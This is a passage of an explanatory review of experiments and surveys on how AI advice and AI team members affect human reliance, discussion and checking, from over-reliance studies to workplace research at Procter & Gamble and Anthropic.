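One dissenting AI reduced over-reliance, making people much more likely to keep a correct answer, but it increased under-reliance, making them much less likely to give up a wrong one. Final accuracy in these cases was no higher with a dissenter, and in the income task it was slightly lower (51 percent, compared with 57 percent without one). Asch's experiments could not reveal this drawback because his majority was always wrong on the trials that counted, so all resistance to it looked like an improvement.

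In panels of five, a single dissenter reduced the rate at which people switched to the majority's answer from 67 to 38 percent in the reoffending task and from 65 to 42 percent in the dating task. The drop in the income task, from 88 to 74 percent, was not statistically significant. When the panel split three to two, people switched even less often, and the advice did not make them more accurate.

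Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign agreement at random; whether the systems agreed depended on their predictions. Unanimous panels were right more often, so people had good reason to follow them more. An AI devil's advocate would differ because it objects on instruction, whether or not the evidence is mixed.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

The fifth reviewer can't tell whether the fault is in the test or the product, so the most useful thing she can say may be that she doesn't know. AI advice seems to make people less willing to say this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated movie. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from an AI model that the researchers chose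 because it got almost all of these questions wrong.

| Experiment | Declined to answer without AI | Declined to answer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: replication with prerecorded advice | 44% | 3% |
| 2: advice on request, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% |
| 2: with payment | 21% | 2% |
| 3: advice on request, no payment | 32% | 2% |
| 3: with payment, and a reminder at each question | 41% | 8% |
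| 4: advice shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% |
| 4: with payment | 39% | 7% |

When there was no payment, people answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2 percent with it. The advice had therefore replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions that they didn't know. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

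People earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The payment made them ask for advice less often, and in the last experiment it roughly doubled how often those with AI advice were right, from 7 to 14 percent. It restored only a little of their willingness to decline.

Taking the advice may have been sensible for people who did not know it was bad, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, since the advice was usually wrong. Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent, and someone who has generally found AI systems reliable could easily expect better odds. The experiments show that people badly misjudged this model, but it is less clear that they had stopped thinking. The researchers also point out that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the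 advice is usually right. The newer models they tried on the same questions often answered correctly, except on the hardest one.

These participants all worked alone, but the result is also relevant to the private notes reviewers might write before a meeting. A reviewer who asks the AI system about the strange record and gets a fluent explanation may lose the doubt they would have written down.

### Cognitive surrender

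*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Participants attempted seven short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that seems right at first glance. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked without AI and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers set the chatbot to give the correct answer on a random selection of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a short justification, on the rest.

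People without AI solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71 percent when it was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong. Average confidence was 77 percent among people with the chatbot and 65 percent among those without AI. The chatbot users' confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers rose.

When people in the study consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 80 percent of the time. They consulted it about half the time, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42 percent of all the puzzles where it was faulty. Some of them would have made the same mistake unaided, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one. People without AI got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, and the faulty chatbot raised that error rate by about 14 percentage points, which is still a substantial harm.

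In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent among those who got neither. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Because participants got pay and feedback together, the experiment can't show which one helped. Marcoccia and colleagues offered small payments without feedback and found weaker effects, which hints that feedback matters, though the tasks were very different.

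### Time pressure combined with AI advice

Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and let 257 others take as long as they liked. People who consulted the chatbot accepted its wrong answers about equally often in both groups, 72 percent of the time with the deadline and 75 percent without. With the deadline, however, the share of people who rejected a wrong answer and then solved the puzzle was about 12 percentage points lower, at 6 percent. More people rejected the wrong answer but failed to find the right one, and the researchers counted running out of time as a failure.

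An accurate chatbot more than offset the effect of the deadline. Under time pressure, people who used it at least twice solved 71 percent of the puzzles on which it was accurate, while people solved only 33 percent of the puzzles they had to do without it.

AI support had similarly mixed effects on medical experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which extends work by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, half of them under time pressure. AI support improved their estimates overall and partly offset the harm from hurrying. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts relied on the AI more when they were hurried, and those with more professional experience relied on it less.

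A deadline did not make people accept wrong advice more often in either experiment. The pathology experts' larger errors could still matter for a release team with a cutoff for acceptable risk, since a larger error is more likely to put the team on the wrong side of that cutoff. Neither experiment involved a group, and a deadline might do more harm in a meeting, where it also limits how much people tell each other.

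### Over-reliance against under-reliance

The harm from over-reliance depends on how often the AI is wrong. In a rough calculation from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a chatbot that is right a fraction a of the time solve 71a + 31.5(1 − a) percent of the puzzles. This exceeds the 45.8 percent that people solve alone if a is above about 0.36. At 95 percent accuracy, people with the chatbot would solve 69 percent, assuming they used it in the same way. Many of their remaining errors would then come from not asking for help or rejecting correct answers.

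*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found similar results on a more realistic task, in which people reviewed court cases with AI help. The reviewers accepted some incorrect recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by over-relying on it.

Measures of over-reliance are hard to compare. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, counted every wrong decision on a question where the AI was wrong. By that measure, tutors who saw only the AI's label over-relied 66 percent of the time and online workers 76 percent. People who saw no AI suggestion also scored above zero, because they made mistakes of their own, but they scored significantly lower than people who saw one. The quiz study's 1.7 percent comes from a much narrower definition. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate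 Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed way to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so the results may overstate how easily AI misleads specialists.

Asking people to answer before they see the advice might explain some of the differences. The quiz players answered first, as did the ChatBench workers whom Kong and colleagues found to give AI advice too little weight. But Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also answered first, and they gave up between 58 and 79 percent of their correct answers when three AI systems unanimously contradicted them. Knowledge of the subject may also matter, since the quiz players knew theirs well, while a person guessing a stranger's income has little reason to insist on an answer.

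There is much less evidence about teams than about individuals. In two experiments that compared them directly, Skitka found that pairs were no better than individuals at catching the aid's errors, and Chiang and colleagues found that groups followed the AI more than individuals did but were no more accurate. The quiz teams did far better, but we can't tell from the study whether this was because they were teams, were experts or saw results so quickly. It would be a mistake to assume that five reviewers will catch an error that one would miss, but there is also no good evidence that discussion usually makes reviewers worse at catching errors.

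Most of these experiments report average accuracy, which gives equal weight to over-reliance and under-reliance. In the release review, over-reliance is more harmful. If launching with a faulty identity check would do fifty times as much harm as a two-day delay, and the two days would settle the question, it is worth investigating whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2 percent. The fifth reviewer could therefore think the AI summary is almost certainly right and still have good reason to hold up the launch.

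## Experiments on how an AI member changes discussion

In most experiments on AI advice, people saw an answer and then accepted or rejected it. An AI system can also join the discussion by posting messages alongside the human members. This could change what people tell each other even if everything the AI writes is true.

### A talkative AI in a three-person team

In the autumn of 2025, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, put about 80 undergraduates into teams that communicated only by text chat. Seventeen teams had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI member built on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The researchers published the results in July 2026 as *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*.

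SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the task, in which each team had about 18 minutes to decide whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded near a summit with a storm building. Teams also had to justify their decision to the authority that would approve it. Midway through, the researchers revealed that the climber had ignored weather warnings and set off without registering a route. The AI played a team member called "Clever Lamarr" and had instructions to avoid the service tone of a chatbot.

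The researchers measured the chats with Group Communication Analysis, a method that compares each message with earlier messages from the same person and the other members. If one student mentions the storm and another replies about it, the first has had social impact and the second has been responsive.

| Measure | The AI, compared with the students | Students with an AI, compared with students in all-human teams |
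|---|---|---|
| Participation: how much a member contributes | Highest in all 16 teams | Lower |
| Internal cohesion: how consistent a member is with their own earlier messages | Highest or joint highest in 14 of 16 teams | No significant difference |
| Responsivity: how much a member takes up what others write | No significant difference | Lower (0.065 against 0.098) |
| Social impact: how much others take up what a member writes | No significant difference | Lower (0.068 against 0.099) |
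| Newness: how much new information a member adds | Lower | No significant difference |
| Communication density: how much meaning each message carries | Lower | No significant difference |

The AI wrote the most and added the least new information. Students who worked with it were about a third less responsive than students in all-human teams, and others took up about a third less of what they wrote. They also felt less valued, accepted and connected, rating their belonging at 4.58 on average, against 5.27 in all-human teams. This difference was borderline significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. The students also gave lower ratings for status, or how equally the team shared voice and influence, and that difference was clearly significant.

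For a release team, the fall in responsivity is the most worrying of these results. Teams turn doubts into findings by asking questions such as "which record?", and people who take up less of what their colleagues say will probably ask fewer of them. The amount of new information in students' messages did not differ significantly from that in all-human teams. It should have been higher if lower responsivity was a healthy sign that students echoed each other less and thought more independently.

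The students' lower participation is less surprising if it was measured as a share of the conversation, because when the AI takes more than a third, the two students must average less than a third each. A human who talked as much would have had the same effect.

A bigger problem is that the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding an AI from the effect of removing a person. A student in an AI team had one other human to talk to, while a student in an all-human team had two. Including teams of two students without an AI would have helped. In a consultant's review, *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, Graffius (2026) raises this objection and several others. Only three of the students in the AI teams were men. The researchers limited each AI message to 50 tokens (roughly 40 words), which may partly explain why the messages contained so little. The study also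 had no strong measure of decision quality, so it does not show that the AI teams made worse decisions. Graffius accepts the findings for this setting but thinks that a more capable or deliberately quieter AI might not have the same effect.

Other AI members have also talked a lot. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the Irvine group, found that AI members based on GPT-4 led the team's thinking but were verbose and repetitive, while the humans took on more social roles. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), the AI talked more than the humans in mixed teams, and members of all-human teams talked longer and more often than members of mixed teams. Mixed teams also performed worse, and the study suggests this may be partly because they communicated less.

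### An AI member in a hidden-profile task

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 81 teams of students in Germany a hidden-profile task, which, unlike the mountain rescue, has a correct answer. The teams chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad.

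Each person had ten minutes to memorize 24 of the 40 facts: 16 that everyone received and eight that nobody else did. The shared facts made the best candidate look weak. Teams then talked face to face for up to 30 minutes, and each person earned an extra €3 if the team chose correctly.

Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, based on GPT-3.5, that had all 40 facts and would recommend the best candidate. In a third set of teams, Alex replaced one of the three people and had only that person's 24 facts, so it recommended one of the worse candidates. The researchers told the teams that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

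| | Three people, no AI | Three people and a fully informed AI | Two people and a partly informed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Common facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Separately held facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Average trust in the AI, out of 5 | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

The fully informed AI more than doubled the success rate, a large benefit on a task that groups have struggled with since the 1980s. Six of the seven all-human teams that chose correctly had a member who favored the best candidate from the start, whereas success in teams with the fully informed AI was unrelated to members' initial opinions. Nine of the 28 teams with this AI still chose a worse candidate, although every team would have chosen correctly if it had asked for the AI's recommendation and followed it.

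The partly informed AI brought out more facts but did not improve decisions. Teams discussed the eight facts known only to Alex more than those known to only one human, although the difference was clear for just one of the two humans. They also asked Alex to repeat itself more often and questioned its answers more. Even so, all eight teams that chose correctly already had a member who preferred the best candidate.

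Zercher and colleagues think the explanation is social validation, the tendency to rely more on information that someone else can confirm. When Alex had all the information, at least one person had memorized each of its facts. When it had only part of the information, nobody could confirm eight of its facts, and members may have treated them as possible errors. *AI as a Team Member* (2026), the University of Mannheim's summary of the study, makes the stronger claim that people trust information from an AI only if they can verify it against their own knowledge.

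The experiment did not test that explanation. The partly informed AI held facts that nobody could confirm, but it also gave bad advice and took the place of a human member. Teams might have distrusted it because its recommendation looked wrong. A better test would use an AI that held the same unconfirmable facts but made no recommendation.

Some of the distrust was justified, since 13 of the 22 teams with usable recordings avoided the AI's bad recommendation. But at most eight of those 13 can have chosen the best candidate, so at least five rejected the AI's choice and then made a different wrong one. To find the best candidate, teams needed to combine Alex's facts with their own while ignoring its conclusion, which is harder than trusting or distrusting Alex entirely.

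The release reviewers could confirm almost none of the AI summary's facts from memory, but unlike the students, they can open the records. The fully informed version of Alex had every relevant fact and would list them all if asked, so it is a poor model for the four-page summary. A summary that mentioned the false identity check might help the release team just as much.

### Asking for facts or pulling them together

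An AI member might also help without knowing anything about the candidates, by getting people to share what they know. Hsu (2026) tested this in a Taiwanese master's thesis, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*. Groups of three people and an AI agent worked on another hidden profile task on the messaging app LINE. In some groups the agent asked members for information, in others it combined what they had said, and in others it did both. In the control groups it did not intervene.

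The control groups decided most accurately and felt most in control of their decisions. The agent that only asked questions got people to reveal more of the facts that each held separately, but this added to their mental load, and satisfaction and decision quality fell. People thought the agent that only pulled information together was helpful, but it did not get them to share enough to decide better.

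Combining the two functions produced a positive interaction, meaning that the combination did better than the separate effects would predict, but it could still do worse than no intervention. In a hypothetical example, 70 percent of control groups choose correctly, compared with 50 percent of groups whose agent only asks questions and 60 percent of groups whose agent only integrates. If the two losses added up, 40 percent of groups with the combined agent would choose correctly. A result of 60 percent would be a positive interaction of 20 percentage points, but still 10 points below the control groups.

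Hsu's thesis lists members' initial correct preferences among its limitations. In Zercher and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the successful teams without a fully informed AI had a member who preferred the correct option from the start. If Hsu's control groups happened to have more such members, they could have done best for reasons unrelated to the agent. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an AI member by how much information it draws out, because the group also has to make sense of that information.

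### Supportive and contrarian AI members

Unlike Hsu, who varied what the agent did, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) varied its manner in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*. They recruited 905 adults online, most working full-time, and put them in groups of three for a ten-minute text chat. The groups ranked items for surviving in the cold, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote something creative. In some groups, one or two members were AI agents with ordinary names such as Kevin or Bob. The researchers did not tell participants that any AI was involved, and participants were poor at spotting it.

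Contrarian agents, which challenged and questioned, lowered psychological safety (the shared belief that raising a doubt or admitting an error will not be punished) and the quality of discussion as rated by outsiders. Supportive agents, which encouraged others and worked toward consensus, improved the quality of discussion and had no effect on psychological safety.

A contrarian AI could therefore make it harder for a hesitant human to speak, even if its objections might be worth hearing. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, a single dissenting AI helped people keep their correct answers, but nobody had to voice a doubt in front of it. The fifth reviewer would have to, and she might expect the AI to criticize her half-understood record as harshly as it criticizes everyone else's ideas.

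The good result for supportive agents also calls for caution, because outsiders may rate a pleasant, orderly conversation highly even when the group overlooks something important. Janis would have been wary of a member whose job is to build consensus. The study does show that an AI member need not make discussion worse. It is weaker evidence about agents that a company openly introduces as AI, because participants may have taken the contrarian agent for a rude stranger. The effects remained after the researchers accounted for how well each person detected the AI, but suspecting that Kevin is a machine is different from being told so by a manager.

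### Why people might tell each other less

One possible mechanism is lost speaking time. Reading an AI's messages leaves people less time to write their own, even though a text chat, unlike a spoken meeting, lets everyone contribute at once. If an AI posted 40 messages of 35 words each and people read 240 words a minute, its messages would take nearly six minutes to read, or about a third of the Irvine session.

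Nixon and colleagues found that the more of the conversation the AI took up, the less valued students felt (a correlation of −0.52). With only 16 teams, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8. They did not vary how much the AI talked, so its share might have been large partly because students said little. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that speaking time isn't the whole explanation, because supportive and contrarian agents both took up space in the chat but had opposite effects on the quality of discussion.

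The Irvine data give little support to the other possibility, that people defer to the AI because its text is fluent and confident. The AI wrote more than anyone else, but students responded to its messages no more than to each other's. However, responding to a message doesn't mean agreeing with it, since "you're wrong about the storm" is also a response. Zercher and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against general deference, because more than half of the teams rejected the partly informed AI's recommendation. Chiang and colleagues' groups did defer more than individuals, but their members had no separate facts to weigh against the AI's prediction.

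Third, people who can ask an AI may have less need to ask a colleague. The best evidence comes from outside teams. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks met more people in person, spent more time socializing and felt somewhat less lonely. In written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The experiment did not measure whether they got better information this way, or whether colleagues in particular talked more.

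*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) proposes a version of this mechanism for teams under deadline. Each member works in an AI session that the others can't see, and attention shifts from the shared work to these sessions. One team described AI as a "multiplier for personal work not team work." Another received a summary drafted by Claude that was full of acronyms its members didn't understand. These are anecdotes, and the paper presents the idea as a hypothesis. It predicts that, under the same time pressure, members of teams using AI will communicate less with each other than members of similar teams without it, but nobody in the sprint tested this.

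An AI can also remove a reason for small talk. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) points out that human colleagues have to build rapport, support each other and repair conflicts, while an AI partner needs none of this. Communication may then focus more on the task. That would save time, but a team might also lose some of the familiarity that helped acquainted groups pool their clues in Gruenfeld and colleagues' murder-mystery experiments.

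In Zercher and colleagues' recordings, teams mentioned more facts when they had a chatbot and discussed facts more after consulting it, which suggests that an AI does not always reduce exchange between people. Some of those facts may have come from the screen instead of members' memories, but people still said them aloud to each other. The setting may have helped, since Alex ran on a laptop and answered questions while people talked, whereas Clever Lamarr posted in the only channel the students had. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the setting made the difference, but a company could easily test this by giving some teams an AI that posts freely and others the same AI that answers only when asked.

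There is also little sign so far that an AI member makes people stop trying. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks studied seven groups of four who brainstormed and evaluated ideas with a chatbot. Some participants left work to the AI, but most used it to extend their own ideas, and the researchers concluded that AI does not inherently increase social loafing. Seven groups are too few to rule out a moderate increase.

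### Longer contact and newer models

Nixon and colleagues tested whether the gap between AI teams and all-human teams widened during the session. Their four tests around the point when the climber's recklessness came out found no such change, and they concluded that the harm was "immediate rather than emergent." But tests on small samples often miss real changes, and 18 minutes gives people little time to adapt. Students who found the AI repetitive might learn to skim its messages by the third meeting, or a manager might tell it to post less.

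*Out of sync* (2026) followed groups with an AI member for five weeks. People could rate the AI as unhelpful while their view of the team's collaboration improved. A single session therefore can't show how a standing team will work over time, and a low opinion of the AI doesn't mean the humans are collaborating badly. However, these ratings measure how people felt about collaboration, not whether they shared what they knew.

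The models in these experiments were also far weaker than those that companies use now. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the Irvine team chose one of Google's cheapest models. A current model would probably repeat itself less and add more information, which should reduce long messages that contain little. But it would also be more useful to consult, so members might have even less reason to turn to each other.

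## Field experiments and surveys in workplaces

Studies of employees can show whether AI weakens the habit of asking colleagues for help, which students who meet once for an experiment don't have. The workplace evidence consists of one large randomized experiment and several surveys in which employees describe their own work.

### The experiment at Procter & Gamble

Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day developing an idea for their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one research and development specialist and one commercial specialist, who worked together online. Employees given the AI tool first had an hour of training on it.

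Participants came up with five ideas, chose one and wrote it up as a full proposal. Experts who did not know which group a proposal came from scored its quality from 1 to 10. The table shows how far each group's average quality was above the average for people working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Proposals | Average quality | Share in the top tenth | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
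| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 (baseline) | 5.8% | 381 |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% | 412 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% | 886 |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% | 925 |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. AI helped pairs less than it helped individuals, and the gain for pairs (about 0.15) was not statistically significant. Pairs with AI wrote the most top proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI could also be due to chance (p = 0.19). The researchers estimate very roughly, from the difference between the two gains, that 60 percent of AI's benefit to a lone worker replaced what a colleague would have contributed. If so, a busy employee has a good reason to work with AI instead of a colleague.

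Among people working alone without AI, research staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Pairs without AI tended to write proposals that were either technical or commercial, probably because one partner dominated, while pairs with AI wrote more mixed ones. The effect on pairs looks small. The study's measure of how far proposals split into two clusters fell from 0.564 to 0.482, and a flat distribution would score about 0.556.

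Mixed proposals help when a company is inventing products, but a release team relies on its specialists to notice different things. If AI leads an engineer and a fraud expert to see a product in the same way, they may start to overlook the same faults. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because a person whose proposal covers both sides of the business may still notice only the technical mistakes in someone else's.

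### What the experiment did not measure

The researchers did not measure how many mistakes the AI made or how many the participants caught. The experts could take points off for an unworkable idea, but they might miss a false claim about a material or a market as easily as the participants did. The AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many of the AI-assisted proposals, but this doesn't prove the participants were careless, since they may have read every sentence closely before keeping it.

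The choice among the five ideas came closest to testing judgment. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for participants with AI and 20 percent expected by chance. With so few pairs, the 13-point gap is only about two standard errors, so it is suggestive at best. The researchers suggest that AI tends to affirm people's ideas, or that people know an idea less well if they didn't work it out themselves. They also note that participants may not have consulted the AI at this step.

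Participants with AI still ended up with better ideas, because all five were better to begin with, so Procter & Gamble should benefit overall. But a release review consists almost entirely of judging what others have produced. If AI does weaken judgment, reviewers would do that job less well and get little of the benefit.

Participants with AI were also 9 percentage points less likely to expect to rank in the top tenth than people working alone without it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, by contrast, people with a chatbot were more confident. The difference may arise because the Procter & Gamble question asked participants to compare themselves with others. Participants did not know that others were working under different conditions, so those with AI may have assumed that their rivals had it too.

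The experiment provides little evidence about whether AI leads people to stop consulting each other, because the researchers put the pairs together and gave them a joint task. In an ordinary week, each person would have decided whether to call the other. The partners were also mostly unfamiliar with each other and worked together for one day. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved and had earlier paid one of the researchers, Karim Lakhani, as a consultant, though the researchers state that they kept full intellectual independence.

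### Asking AI instead of a colleague

In October 2026, *Harvard Business Review* published a survey of more than a thousand desk workers in 20 industries by Kate Niederhoffer, Jeffrey Hancock and three colleagues. In *AI can weaken relationships between people*, Werdmuller (2026) writes that trust and coordination drop by at least 20 percent when people start asking AI instead of a colleague. He also quotes the survey's more cautious wording, that trust and coordination "seemed to erode."

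SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) gives more figures from what appears to be the same survey, by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab. In it, 83 percent of workers reported using AI in place of a colleague for quick answers, and 37 percent for routine chats or check-ins. Only 20 percent habitually went to AI rather than to colleagues, yet 49 percent said their teammates asked AI first and came to them less often as a result.

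The last two figures can both be right. If one worker in five habitually asks AI first and such workers are spread evenly, a member of a five-person team has a 59 percent chance of having at least one as a teammate. But the 49 percent figure also depends on people knowing why a colleague didn't call, and some of those colleagues may have been busy or had nothing to ask.

If colleagues ask each other fewer questions, checking could suffer even when every question gets a good answer. SmarterArticles quotes a manager at a building materials company who said, "No one really asks me anything anymore." Someone in his position no longer hears what others are working on, so he can't mention a fact that would change their plans. People also learn who knows what by asking around. In the survey, 71 percent of daily AI users called their team highly specialized, compared with 56 percent of infrequent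 users. The researchers apparently think daily users get a false impression of specialization from working with a tool that seems to know everything. But the impression might equally be accurate, if specialized teams use AI more.

### Reverse causation

Suppose the fifth reviewer's colleagues brushed aside her last three questions, so when she finds the strange record, she asks the AI system instead. In a survey, she would appear as someone who consults AI rather than her teammates and doesn't trust them much. Her lack of trust led her to the AI, but someone reading the survey could easily conclude that using AI had damaged her trust. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is the cause.

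Reverse causation alone could produce a gap as large as the one Werdmuller reports. In a hypothetical group of 100 employees, AI has no effect on anyone's trust in colleagues. Half work in good teams and rate that trust at 5 out of 6, and half work in bad teams and rate it at 3. In the good teams, 20 percent of people usually ask AI first, compared with 70 percent in the bad teams. The 45 people who ask AI first report an average trust of 3.4, and the other 55 report 4.5. Trust is 23 percent lower among those who ask AI first, but taking the AI away would not raise it.

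Niederhoffer and colleagues mention a motive that would work this way, writing that some people avoid colleagues out of "fear of judgment." A third factor, such as a tight deadline, could also lead a team to talk less and use AI more, without either change causing the other.

None of this shows that AI is harmless. In a randomized experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks spent more time with others. This is good evidence that AI use can reduce contact, although the experiment did not measure trust at work. Distrust and AI use may also reinforce each other, if people who distrust their colleagues ask AI instead and so miss conversations that might have rebuilt the trust. Researchers could learn more by following the same teams for a year to see whether AI use or distrust rises first. A company could run a better test by giving an AI tool to randomly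 chosen teams a few months before the rest.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 records of work with Claude Code (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). The employees estimated that they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and that it made them 50 percent more productive. They also thought that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it.

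People had come to ask Claude first about things they once asked colleagues. One employee sent 80 to 90 percent of questions to Claude, but was also asking far more questions than before. Someone who changes in both ways can still ask colleagues almost as many questions as before. For example, a person who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week, and now asks 60 in total and sends 85 percent to Claude, still asks colleagues nine.

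About half of the interviewees reported no change in how their team collaborated, which resembles Gallup's finding for frequent AI users. Others had less contact with colleagues. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but acknowledged that they now got better answers and learned faster. Some liked no longer having to take up a colleague's time.

The study also describes a "paradox of supervision." People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but they may lose those skills if Claude does the coding. One engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way," which someone with less experience might have accepted. Several people worried that they no longer learned how a system worked by struggling to fix it, and some occasionally worked without Claude to stay in practice. Between February and August 2025, the average longest run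 of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2.

Anthropic did not test the engineers' skills, so the study shows that they worry about losing skills but not whether they have lost any. The study also had no comparison group without Claude. The respondents worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and did not answer anonymously, which could have made them more positive. Only 64 of the 207 people Anthropic contacted directly took part, and the other 68 respondents answered a general invitation, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. That was in 2025, and Claude now writes nearly all of the company's code, so the question of who can still supervise it is more pressing than these answers suggest.

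### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in many occupations about how much they think about what AI gives them. All of them used AI at work at least once a week, and most were under 35. The participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically about each one, which in practice often meant checking the output. They said yes for 59 percent of the tasks.

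People were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own. This could be automation bias, or people may know which tasks AI does well. Someone who asks AI for a polite email and sends it after a glance has probably not made a mistake. The researchers would have needed to know how often the AI was wrong on these tasks to tell whether people's confidence in it was justified.

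Causation could run backward here too, since a person who rarely checks an AI system's work rarely finds errors in it and so remains confident. Lee and colleagues also relied on participants to notice and remember their own thinking, and a careful person may recall more lapses than a careless one. Participants said they skipped critical thinking partly because they lacked time or didn't see checking as their job, and training people to distrust AI would solve neither problem.

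### A German survey of team decisions

The other surveys mostly concern individual work, but Schirmer, Fußwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Decision-Making Processes in Teams*, asked 461 employees in Germany to recall one decision their team had made and rate the process on six criteria: suitable framing of the problem, clear values, creative alternatives, reliable information, sound reasoning and commitment to carrying out the decision. Most of these resemble Janis and Mann's criteria for vigilance. Commitment is an exception, because a team suffering from groupthink could also be highly committed to its decision.

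Employees who rated the process higher also considered the decision more successful, and the relationship was strong (a standardized coefficient of 0.75). But they gave both ratings afterward, so hindsight may explain part of this link, as Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge. Employees also rated the process higher when they considered the decision important and felt that their company provided resources, trusted the team and tolerated mistakes.

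The results on AI are much weaker. In the November 2023 survey, only 40 of the 461 respondents had used AI in the decision they described. The researchers compared them with 40 randomly chosen people who had not used it and were asked to imagine that they had. On a six-point scale, users rated AI's contribution to the quality of the process 4.7 on average, and non-users rated it 2.7. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that AI supports high-quality decisions, but they compared users' experience with what non-users imagined, and did not compare decisions made with and without AI. People who expect AI to help are also more likely to use it.

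Another of their results suggests that the ratings partly reflect general attitudes to AI. People who trusted AI more rated it higher, and this relationship was about as strong among those who had only imagined using it (0.70) as among those who had used it (0.66). The AI systems ranged from text generators to a surgical robot, so even a sound comparison would have provided little evidence about reading a shared summary.

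### Higher output with less contact

The gains in output and the reported losses in contact and checking concern different things, so they don't contradict each other. Brouwers (2026), in *AI can make everyone work faster. What happens to the team?*, describes an example from Josette Gevers, a professor at Eindhoven University of Technology. Two software developers each get stuck and ask AI instead of each other. Both finish sooner, then discover that their solutions don't fit together.

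Skipping the conversation may still be worthwhile. If Bob and Inge each save two hours and a mismatch takes ten hours to repair, they save time on average if mismatches happen less than 40 percent of the time. The risk is probably far lower for routine questions. Skipping the conversation is harder to justify when it could lead to a harmful product rather than a wasted day.

A company's employees could talk to each other less without their remaining conversations getting worse, or talk as often but less well. The Irvine students became less responsive during a discussion, whereas the workplace surveys mostly concern discussions that never took place.

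The conflict is more direct for checking, because careful reading takes time that a reviewer could spend approving more work. Suppose 2 percent of code changes contain a serious fault. A reviewer who reads 100 changes carefully and catches 80 percent of the faults misses 0.4 on average. If she reads 200 changes quickly and catches half the faults, she misses two. Her output doubles, but the number of missed faults rises fivefold, which a count of approved changes does not measure.

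## Reports of real failures: two space shuttles and two AI companies

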